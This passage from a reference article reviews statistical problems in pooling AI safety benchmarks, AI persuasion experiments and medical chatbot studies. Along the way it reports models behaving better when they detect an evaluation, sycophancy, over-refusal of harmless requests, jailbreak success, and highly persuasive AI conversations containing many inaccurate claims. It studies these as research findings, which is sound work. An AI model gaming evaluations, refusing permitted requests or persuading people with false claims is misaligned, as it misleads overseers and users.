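| Refusal rate | Harmful requests refused (higher is better) | Harmless requests refused (lower is better) |
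| Attack success | Every attack that gets past the model's safeguards | Only attacks that use distinct strategies |

Attack success also depends on the assumed threat. Some of the catalogued metrics grade how severe the resulting harm would be, and others measure how much a defence reduces the model's vulnerability. Solanke acknowledges that there is still no systematic count of such clashes, so the catalogue shows that they exist but not how common they are. A pool of these benchmarks would also be narrow, since 165 of the 195 are in English only.

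Psychologists routinely pool studies that use different scales by converting every result to Cohen's d, and an AI analyst could similarly express every result as a change between two model versions. This solves the problem of units, but it doesn't help if the benchmarks measure different things. An update that makes a model refuse more requests of every kind would improve its score for refusing harmful requests and worsen its score for answering harmless ones. The average of the two scores could show no change even though the model's behaviour had changed a great deal.

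Even within one study, the same metric can measure different things. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores, but only because filters in the developers' online services blocked the prompts before they reached the models. The other scores, from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, came from the models' own answers. A perfect score from a filter is good news for users of the filtered service, but it doesn't show how the model would respond without the filter.

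Studies can also weight kinds of harm differently. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often real users make such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times as high for sexual content. Sexual requests were also over 100 times as common in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request and 900 unrefused sexual requests per 100,000 messages. (The second number is this reference's own calculation, because the figure printed in the paper does not follow from its inputs.) An average that counts every category equally therefore estimates something quite different from the rate of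 failures in use, and neither accounts for the fact that one kind of failure may be much more serious than the other.

### What benchmark papers define and report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 for keywords, screened the matches with a language model, and had 29 experts make the final selection and code each paper. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the papers gave a widely agreed definition. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

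The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, and only 8.1% of them concerned alignment, the category closest to safety. The percentages for safety benchmarks alone could differ, though Bean and colleagues note that alignment benchmarks often target contested ideas such as harmlessness. The coding also involved judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect.

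Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found a similar lack of statistics. Of these, 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed, typically without a confidence interval. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those justified the levels on a principled basis.

A meta-analysis can still include a study that doesn't report a standard error, because an analyst can calculate one from the pass rate and the number of items. But that calculation assumes the items are independent. If the true standard error is three times as large as the calculated one, as Miller found for one benchmark, a fixed-effect analysis gives the study nine times the weight it should.

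### Why twenty studies can count as two

An ordinary meta-analysis also assumes that the studies' errors are independent, so that errors in opposite directions tend to cancel in the average. If studies share test items, models or judges, part of their error is common to all of them and does not cancel. Suppose that k equally precise studies each have variance v, and that the errors of any two studies have a correlation of rho. The variance of their average is (v / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × rho), whereas n independent studies would have a variance of v / n. Setting these equal gives the effective number of studies:

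n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × rho)

Twenty studies with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two (20 / 10.5). Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / rho. Even a thousand studies with that correlation count as fewer than two. A correlation of only 0.1 still reduces twenty studies to about seven.

Overlapping items can easily produce a correlation of 0.5 between studies' errors. In the invented case from the first section, suppose that each of the twenty small studies tests the same two model versions on 100 prompts, and that 50 of those prompts are the same in every study because they come from a popular benchmark. If the models answer a repeated prompt the same way each time, the studies share half of their error variance. The standard error of the pooled drop is then 3.2 pp, compared with 1.0 pp for independent studies. An unselected pool whose estimate equaled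 the true drop of 2 pp would have a 95% interval from a drop of 8.3 pp to a rise of 4.3 pp.

The usual statistics would not reveal the problem, because errors that all the studies share do not make their results differ. The results would have a standard deviation of about 3.1 pp, below the 4.4 pp expected from chance. Estimates of tau and I-squared would therefore tend towards zero, as they did under selective publication, and the pool would look consistent.

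None of the studies discussed here measured rho for published safety evaluations, so 0.5 is only an illustration. But there is good evidence that the overlaps exist. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from existing benchmarks (another passage in the paper gives 38.2% for reuse of earlier benchmarks or human exams). Solanke describes benchmarks that report several headline numbers from one procedure. NESSiE, for example, publishes separate scores for safe answers, helpful answers, and answers that are both, all from the same paired test cases, so entering them as three results would count one experiment three times.

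Models are also related to one another. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 81 models, including 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They caution that models from one developer share training methods and are not independent. A pool that covers many models from a few companies may therefore contain much less information about AI models in general than its size suggests.

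Automated judges are another shared source of error, because a biased judge makes the same mistake in every study that uses it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if both used a language model as the judge, and this predicted similarity better than whether they targeted the same concept. The judges may not be the whole cause, because they score free-text answers while many of the other benchmarks use multiple choice, and answer format can also change scores.

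### Whether safety benchmarks measure one property

Safety benchmarks that share many errors can still measure different properties. Desai and colleagues grouped their benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. Benchmarks for the same capability usually ranked the models similarly, but rank correlations among benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof of bad design, since a concept like bias may have several parts that vary separately. Even so, the average of such scores would have no clear meaning for a developer who wants to know whether an update made a model less safe.

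Stewart and colleagues found a similar problem within one benchmark, Stanford University's public HELM Safety leaderboard. Four of its datasets could measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of these were saturated, with average pass rates of 92 to 94%, so they could hardly distinguish between current models. Pooling saturated datasets with others would pull the estimated difference between two models towards zero, whatever the true difference was.

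The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest. Statistical models with three separate tendencies made clearly better predictions than those with only one. The three tendencies concerned direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright tendency was the most distinct, probably because reproducing a text depends largely on whether the language model memorised it during training. Without the copyright items, separating the other two tendencies improved the predictions only slightly.

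### Pooling answers instead of averages

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to combine safety benchmarks. It uses individual answers from up to 192 chat models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. The two lead authors are independent researchers, and the two senior authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

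Item response theory comes from educational testing, where students may sit different versions of an exam. It estimates properties of the test-takers and of the questions together. For model m and item j, the version used here gives the probability of a safe answer as

P = σ(a_j × (θ_m − b_j))

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's "ability" θ_m is its tendency to give the answer that the benchmark rewards. The difficulty b_j is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of giving that answer, and the discrimination a_j is how sharply the probability rises around that point. An item that nearly every model passes tells an evaluator little about any of them, whereas an item with high discrimination separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it.

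Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all models had the same result, which left 5,067, and fitted this formula to each benchmark separately. They then took the 134 models with complete data and used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations among the eight ability estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

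- Refusal strictness, on which HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark lie at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, a test of whether models answer harmless requests, lies at the other.
- Truthfulness, which links TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests.
- Contextual harm, which links AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with the health benchmark Health-ORSC.

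Some statistical criteria favour two factors rather than three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only the existence of at least two as a robust result. The groups also match the scoring methods. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal group, while both benchmarks in the contextual-harm group were scored by matching strings of text. Given what Desai and colleagues found about judges, some of the grouping may come from the scoring. However, a shared judge would not easily explain why OR-Bench-Hard scores move in the opposite direction, so the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is probably real.

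This conflict affects any average of the scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the raw scores of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which had a mean correlation of −0.18 with one another. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score on all three meant a stricter model, raised the mean correlation to 0.78. But a high reversed average may only mean that a model refuses too much. Statistics can show that two scores conflict, but deciding how much weight to give each requires a judgment about what matters.

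Data on individual answers have further advantages over published averages. An analyst who has estimated the difficulty of each item can place models that answered different items on one scale, so that a gap between their scores doesn't just reflect which items each model received. The analyst can also count repeated items once. In the invented example with a shared core of 50 prompts, the twenty studies contain 1,050 different prompts. Treating them as one test would give a standard error of about 1.4 pp, less than half the 3.2 pp from averaging the twenty published results.

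Item-level data also show how much of a benchmark is redundant. Three fixed tests of 25 items each together used less than 2% of the suite. For refusal strictness and contextual harm, they ranked new models in nearly the same order as the full data, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.89. Random sets of the same size reached 0.90 and 0.87, so careful selection added little. Selection helped more for truthfulness, raising the correlation from 0.67 to 0.83. A pool with thousands of items may therefore provide little more information about how models rank than a much smaller one, although a short test can miss rare failures.

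Some problems are visible only in the pattern of answers. To imitate a model that behaves better when it detects an evaluation, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible during part of a test. A check for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, flagged at least 80% of these runs with a false-positive rate of 10%. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout. A model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch. In another test, a model was available online under the same name for two months, but its scores changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items over that time, compared with the 2.0% expected from ordinary variation. An analyst with only the published averages could have pooled the two sets of results as though they came from the same system.

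Item response theory does not extend the coverage of the original benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues stress that reproducing a benchmark score with a short test does not show that the score predicts safety in deployment.

### Safety scores and general capability

Differences in pooled safety scores can also reflect capability rather than safety. Ren and colleagues tested this in 2024 by combining the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, then calculating the rank correlation between those scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely.

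The correlation with model capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. It was between −0.28 and −0.43 for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and −0.67 for avoiding sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinion back. More capable models tended to know more about ethics but were also more sycophantic. A meta-analysis of ETHICS scores across several generations of models would therefore show steady improvement even if developers had done nothing specifically for safety.

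Later work supports part of this finding but shows it depends on the choice of models. Across 53 models, Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same safety concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a common bias test, behaved more like a measure of reasoning. By contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools when given the chance, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability.

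*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how much the correlation between capability and misalignment scores can change with the models sampled. On benchmarks that test AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools), the correlation was −0.45 among the first 21 models, 0.07 among 19 models added later, and −0.16 among all 40. Among models from the same organisation, the correlations varied in sign and averaged near zero. Differences between companies, such as how each one trains its models, may therefore produce some of the apparent link.

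*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found the same kind of effect across languages. Over 100 combinations of ten models and ten languages, higher scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the analysis removed the average of each model and each language, so a model's knowledge in a particular language barely helped predict its safety there once the model and language were accounted for. Adjusting for capability is therefore not enough in a meta-analysis if the pooled studies mix developers and languages in different proportions.

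### Evidence of selective publication

The invented case assumed that only significant drops in safety are published. Direct evidence of such a filter in AI safety evaluation is thin. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams noted a shortage of negative results but did not measure how many are missing. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, an opinion article, has no data on safety evaluations and relies on figures from other fields. One is from a 2024 review of machine learning for equations that describe fluids, which found that 79% of papers claiming to beat conventional methods had compared against a weak version of those methods. The review also found signs of publication bias. The other figure is from psychology, where 96% of conventional papers supported their hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses,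 which could explain part of that gap. These figures make a similar bias in AI evaluation plausible, but they don't establish its size.

The usual tests for missing studies are hard to apply. Funnel plots require effect sizes, but *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a large review of methods that send each input only to the parts of an AI system that it needs, counted how many reports claimed an improvement. The review therefore compared the share of favourable results in conference and journal papers with the share in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. This can reveal whether conferences and journals prefer favourable results, but it misses any study that was never posted.

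The direction of the bias in published safety benchmarks is also unknown. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, points out that successful new attacks are attractive to publish, while failed attacks and failed replications may never appear. This would make models look more dangerous than they are. Developers have the opposite incentive when they choose which of their own test results to release. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel exactly in a pooled average. Trim-and-fill can't establish the direction either, because opposing biases may leave the funnel plot looking symmetrical.

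Research teams can avoid some of this selection by running every model on every benchmark themselves, as Desai et al. and Fonseca Rivera et al. did. They then have all the results, whatever they show. But they still depend on items that earlier authors chose to publish, and a benchmark that every model passes is less likely to attract attention than one that exposes failures.

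## A seven-study meta-analysis and larger experiments on AI persuasion

Unlike safety benchmarks, AI persuasion research has both a formal meta-analysis and large preregistered experiments on related questions. At first sight their results conflict, because the meta-analysis puts the average difference between AI and human persuaders close to zero, whereas two later sets of experiments found AI systems clearly ahead. Selective publication of striking results can't easily explain this difference, since the larger effect comes from the big experiments and not, as in the magnesium case, from the small studies.

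Persuasion is a normal part of politics and commerce, but a system that persuades well lets its users influence very many people cheaply. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, name foreign interference, manipulation of vulnerable groups and mass misinformation as the main dangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that companies that build the most persuasive systems could also gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Participants in that paper's experiments were poor judges of accuracy, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05).

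### An average close to zero

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched five databases in May 2025 for experiments that directly compared a language model with human persuaders. Seven studies from the 112 distinct records met their criteria. They excluded four others because the papers lacked the necessary statistics and their authors did not supply them.

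The seven studies had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 effects, measured in Hedges' g (Cohen's d with a correction for small samples). A positive value means the AI was more persuasive. The random-effects average was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. I-squared was 76%, so most of the variation in results reflected something other than chance.

The studies measured persuasion in different ways. One counted how often people followed advice in a quiz, several asked about support for a policy, and one asked readers how effective they found pro-vaccination messages. A reader can call a message effective without changing their mind. When a study reported several outcomes, Hölbling and colleagues chose the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour, but some studies reported only ratings.

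Nearly half of the participants (8,411) come from one study, in which Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested a chatbot based on an older Claude model in 2025. A fixed-effect analysis would give that study's two effects about 48% of the weight. A random-effects analysis gives them about a quarter, by a rough calculation from the sample sizes. Five of the seven studies supply two effects each, and Hölbling and colleagues treat all 12 effects as independent, so the confidence interval may be too narrow.

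### Conflicting bias checks

Hölbling and colleagues ran two checks for missing studies, which gave conflicting results. Egger's test fits the same kind of line as PET and checks whether its slope differs from zero. The slope did differ (p = 0.018), so small studies tended to give different results from large ones. Trim-and-fill added no studies.

One small study with an extreme result can tilt Egger's regression line, whereas trim-and-fill works from the ranks of the effects and adds effects only when the imbalance is more general. The funnel plot contains one such study, Salvi and colleagues' preregistered experiment *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which people debated either a human or GPT-4. In some debates, GPT-4 also received personal data about its opponent. GPT-4 with this data was more persuasive in 64.4% of the debate pairs in which the two sides were not equally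 persuasive. The meta-analysis counts 300 participants for each of the study's two effects, which implies a standard error of about 0.12, so chance may have contributed to the extreme result.

Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low, and attribute the significant Egger's test to the small number of studies and the large variation between them. Large variation can cause a false positive, but having few studies normally makes a significant result less likely. The trim-and-fill result is weak reassurance because that method often misses bias. It is also unclear which result authors and journals would have preferred, since finding that a chatbot is more persuasive than people and finding that it is less persuasive are both publishable.

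### Five coefficients for twelve effects

To find out why AI might be more persuasive in some studies than in others, Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the effect differed by model family, by topic, and between conversations and single messages. None of these factors was significant alone. When they entered all of them into one regression, it explained 82% of the variance between studies, and every coefficient was significant.

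That model has six free parameters (five coefficients and an intercept), fitted to 12 effects. By the paper's own coding, those effects fall into only seven combinations of model family, topic and format. Six parameters can match the averages of seven groups almost perfectly, whatever caused the differences between them, so the 82% is not good evidence for these three factors.

The coefficient for format, for example, implies that AI does 0.49 worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations. But no two studies in the pool used the same model family on the same kind of topic in both formats. The regression therefore compares GPT-4 debates about politics with GPT-4 stories about health, then corrects for the topic using studies of messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. When Hölbling and colleagues compared the formats alone, the difference was 0.05, with an interval from 0.20 in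 favour of conversation to 0.10 in favour of single messages.

The fitted model also predicts an AI advantage of 0.44 for GPT-4 chatbots that discuss health, a combination that none of the seven studies tested. It ranks the GPT-3 generation 0.22 above the GPT-4 generation, although the simple comparison slightly favored GPT-4. The coding is also uncertain, because the paper reports seven single-message effects in one passage and eight in another. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may overfit, meaning that it may describe chance features of these studies, and this warning deserves more weight than the 82%.

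### The range of likely effects

A more useful summary is a prediction interval, which covers the effect in a new setting. The published figures allow an approximate calculation. The confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.036 for the average. If the 12 effects had equal weights, the variance of each would be 12 × 0.036², or about 0.0155. I-squared attributes 76% of this to real differences, which gives a tau of about 0.11. With 12 effects the multiplier t is about 2.2, so the interval is

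0.02 ± 2.2 × √(0.11² + 0.036²), or roughly −0.23 to 0.28.

This is only an approximation because the weights were not equal. Estimating each study's sampling error from its number of participants instead gives a tau of about 0.10 and an interval from −0.21 to 0.26, so assuming equal weights doesn't change the result much.

At the top of the first interval, a randomly chosen person who heard from the AI would end up more favourable than a randomly chosen person who heard from a human about 58% of the time. At the bottom, the figure would be 44%. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the AI has an advantage above 0.1 in roughly one setting in four, and humans have an advantage that large in about one in eight.

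An equivalence test on the average effect would miss how much the effect varies between studies. The 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.08, so with a margin of 0.1 an analyst could declare AI and human persuaders equivalent. That would be correct for the average across these studies, but it would do little to help a developer predict what a particular chatbot will do in a particular campaign.

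### What moves the persuasive effect

The largest experiments on AI persuasion compared AI with a control group, not with human persuaders. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with one of 19 language models and rated the statement again. A model's effect is the difference in final ratings between people who had a persuasive conversation with it and a control group that had no such conversation.

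Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues preregistered all three experiments and state whether they had planned each important analysis. Their planned analysis of model size pooled all the models and found that ten times as much computing power in training went with an extra 1.59 pp of persuasion (interval 1.07 to 2.13). In an unplanned analysis that split the models, the gain was 1.83 pp among those the researchers had tuned for conversation in a uniform way, but 0.32 pp (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among commercial models, which companies tune in different and mostly secret ways. The planned average therefore doesn't establish whether size matters among commercial models.

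That later tuning, called post-training, made a larger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 pp in a direct comparison. A prompt telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Personal information about the participant added only 0.43 pp. Hölbling and colleagues' suggestion that personalisation was the likely reason for the outlying GPT-4 debate study now looks less convincing, although that study used a different design.

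Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also searched for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training. Choosing the best of many conditions tends to overstate the effect, a bias called the winner's curse, so they predicted each conversation's effect with a statistical model fitted to other data, then measured the effect of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. That effect was 15.9 percentage points, against 9.4 for an average condition. In those conversations, 29.7% of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

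### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen and colleagues did include a human comparison. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people through Prolific, an online panel, and tested the models Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On one of two issues, whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower in-state college tuition, some participants talked to a chatbot, others watched a video of a human advocate, and a placebo group watched a video unrelated to politics.

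The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the human video raised it by 13.5 points. The difference of 6.8 points was highly significant, with an interval of roughly 4 to 10 points, assuming the two estimates are independent.

The human advocates appeared on video for 30 to 60 seconds, while the AI held a text conversation with a median of seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. The comparison is fair for a campaign choosing between an advertisement and a chatbot, but it can't show whether the AI argues better than a person would in the same conversation. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A similar increase would raise the human advocates' effect from 13.5 pp to between 19.0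 and 20.5 pp, about the same as the chatbots' effect. The analogy is rough because those percentages come from AI-written text and a different outcome scale, but the format alone could plausibly account for the whole gap.

On the second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault left the human video blank. Chen and colleagues moved the affected participants into the placebo group and used the human effect from their 2025 study instead. That effect was 9.7 pp, but it fell to 5.9 pp after they reweighted it to match the new participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 pp, so their lead is 7.7 pp with the reweighted figure and 3.9 pp (interval roughly 0.5 to 7 pp) with the original one. Much of the apparent advantage on this issue therefore depends on the reweighting.

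A second experiment in November 2025 tested newer models on 6,157 people, without a human group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 pp) and Grok 4 the smallest (11.8 pp). Chen and colleagues preregistered both experiments, including how they would recode a five-point scale into support or no support. In the second experiment, they pooled issues and positions with a random-effects model instead of the preregistered fixed-effect one, and they report that the results hold either way.

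They also reused, word for word, the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best in the British experiments. It gave no overall advantage. It cut the effect from 17.1 to 12.7 pp for GPT-4.1 and from 20.4 to 11.0 pp for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 estimates are imprecise. It seemed to help the Claude models and Grok 4 a little. With preregistration and 76,977 participants, the British experiments had given a reliable average for the models tested up to May 2025, but within months that average was a poor guide to some of those models' successors.

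### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues removed the difference in medium by having everyone type. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In these, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The 295 human persuaders, who could win cash bonuses of £1,000, included ordinary members of an online panel, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers.

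In the first two experiments, on British policy issues, the AI systems shifted attitudes by an average of 13.9 pp relative to the neutral conversation. The debaters' effect was 6.0 pp smaller. Some debaters then received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at important moments, but they still trailed by 4.1 pp. In the third experiment, 19 canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations trailed by 5.9 pp (interval 4.3 to 7.5).

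Speed seems to explain much of the lead. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and pace, its checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 pp, to the level of the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, so it can't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds, but it is consistent with the drop in the AI's effect when its length and pace were limited.

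The experiment's design limits what this finding covers. The platform blocked copying and pasting and did not let human persuaders type while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human messages, but they also prevented experts from using prepared answers, as a campaign worker with a laptop might. The persuaders and participants were strangers who communicated only in writing, so the experiment did not test the effects of voice, face and presence, which a canvasser's skill at the door may depend on.

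The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established (interval 11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio is much less certain because the canvassers' effect could be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

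In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among 2,782 people from the first three experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 pp after a median of ten months, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4 pp. The AI's lead had fallen to 1.5 pp (interval 0.5 to 2.4). Neither persuader had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. Whether the immediate or the later effect matters for safety depends on the threat. An immediate effect may be enough to get a payment or a vote that day, but a lasting change in public opinion would probably require repeated contact.

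### Why the results differ

| Evidence | AI side | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hölbling and colleagues | Single messages and conversations, GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 | Human persuaders of several kinds | g = 0.02 |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Mostly text conversations, models up to May 2025 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 pp in an average condition |
| Chen and colleagues | Text conversations, models from 2025 | Human advocate on video | 20.3 against 13.5 pp |
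| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Text conversations, models from 2025 and 2026 | Experts in text conversations | AI ahead by 4.1 to 6.0 pp |

The British experiments measured the 9.4 pp effect against no conversation, while the meta-analysis compared AI with human persuaders. People may also move opinions by 9.4 pp, so the effect is compatible with no difference between AI and human persuaders and doesn't contradict the meta-analysis.

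Results also depend on who the human opponents are and which outcome is measured. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 formal debates between Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, and 20 experienced debaters. Raters judged the model the winner in 51.2% of them. With 100 debates, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a modest advantage for either side. The raters also judged who debated better, which is different from measuring whether anyone's opinion changed.

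Even the direct comparisons fit within the pooled prediction interval. Assuming that attitude ratings in the expert study had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, a lead of 6 pp equals a g of 0.20 to 0.24. The chatbots' lead over the campaign video converts to about 0.14 or slightly more. Both are well above the pooled average and below the upper limit of 0.28. This is only a modest success for the meta-analysis, because the interval was wide enough to include a substantial human advantage too. Still, someone who had read the interval in 2025 would have had less reason to be surprised in 2026 than someone who had read only the average.

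Format probably explains part of what remains. Seven of the 12 pooled effects come from single messages, where a human author has time to research and revise, so the AI's speed gives it no advantage. The experiment with the slowed-down AI showed that speed matters a great deal in live conversation. But the pool's largest study used conversations and, according to Chen and colleagues, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The British experiments can't show whether conversation favors AI over humans, because they varied the format only for AI persuaders. Human persuaders may also gain from conversation, and only the difference between the two gains would affect a comparison of AI with humans.

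Chen and colleagues favor newer models as the explanation. Their 2025 and 2026 papers used nearly the same procedure, but the AI moved ahead of the human advertisement only in the later one. The AI and the advertisement differed in format both times, so format can't explain the change. Still, a significant result in one study and a non-significant result in another don't establish that the two differ. Results for a single model can also vary between experiments. Grok 4 changed opinions on tuition by 18.8 pp in the first of the 2026 paper's two experiments and by 12.0 pp in the second. The second estimate is very imprecise, and in that experiment the model always argued against participants' existing views, so the drop doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the model.

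The 3.50 pp difference between two versions of GPT-4o is firmer evidence that updates can change persuasiveness, because both versions were tested in the same experiment. That difference is more than half the AI's lead over the debaters. To isolate the effect of newer models on that lead, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an older model, a newer model or a single group of human persuaders, all in the same format. The expert study came closest by including ChatGPT-4o among much newer systems, but its main estimates combine the models.

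## Pooled accuracy studies and a preregistered trial on medical advice

Unlike the persuasion experiments, most research on medical chatbots involves no human participants. Researchers give a model a written case and score its answer. A large meta-analysis has pooled these studies, and a preregistered trial has tested what happens when members of the public consult the models.

### Eighty-three studies of diagnosis

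*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024. Of these, 54 tested GPT-4 and 40 tested GPT-3.5. The models' pooled diagnostic accuracy was 52.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47.0 to 57.1%.

Seventeen of the studies also tested physicians. After adjusting for differences such as medical specialty and type of task, Takita and colleagues found that expert physicians were more accurate than the models by 15.8 pp (interval 4.4 to 27.1). Physicians in training were ahead by only 0.6 pp, which Takita and colleagues call comparable performance. But the interval for this smaller difference runs from 14.5 pp in the models' favour to 15.7 pp in the physicians' favour, so the result would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 10 pp.

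Takita and colleagues rated 63 of the 83 studies (76%) as being at high risk of bias, mainly because of small test sets and undisclosed training data. Small test sets chiefly add noise. By a count from the paper's list of studies, about half used 60 cases or fewer, and the smallest used six. With 60 cases, an accuracy near 52% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Undisclosed training data is a more direct source of bias, because it may include a published case together with its diagnosis. Twenty-five studies used public cases that predated the end of the model's training.

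The funnel plot was also asymmetrical (p = 0.045), which suggests publication bias. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between studies at high and low risk of bias, and Takita and colleagues conclude that the weak studies did little to distort the result. But only 20 studies were at low risk, and accuracy varied so much that this comparison could easily miss a large difference.

That variation matters more to a prospective user than the average does. If each study counts as one equally weighted result, the published interval implies a between-study spread (tau) of about 22 pp and a prediction interval from roughly 8 to 96%. The calculation is rough because many studies tested several models, but it means that a hospital can infer almost nothing from the pooled 52.1% about how one model would perform on its own patients. Differences in prompting may explain part of the spread, but nobody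 could check this because, according to *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, most of the pooled studies did not report their prompts in a standard way.

### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. (This is a separate project from the benchmark review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues.) Three groups each used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or the National Health Service website.

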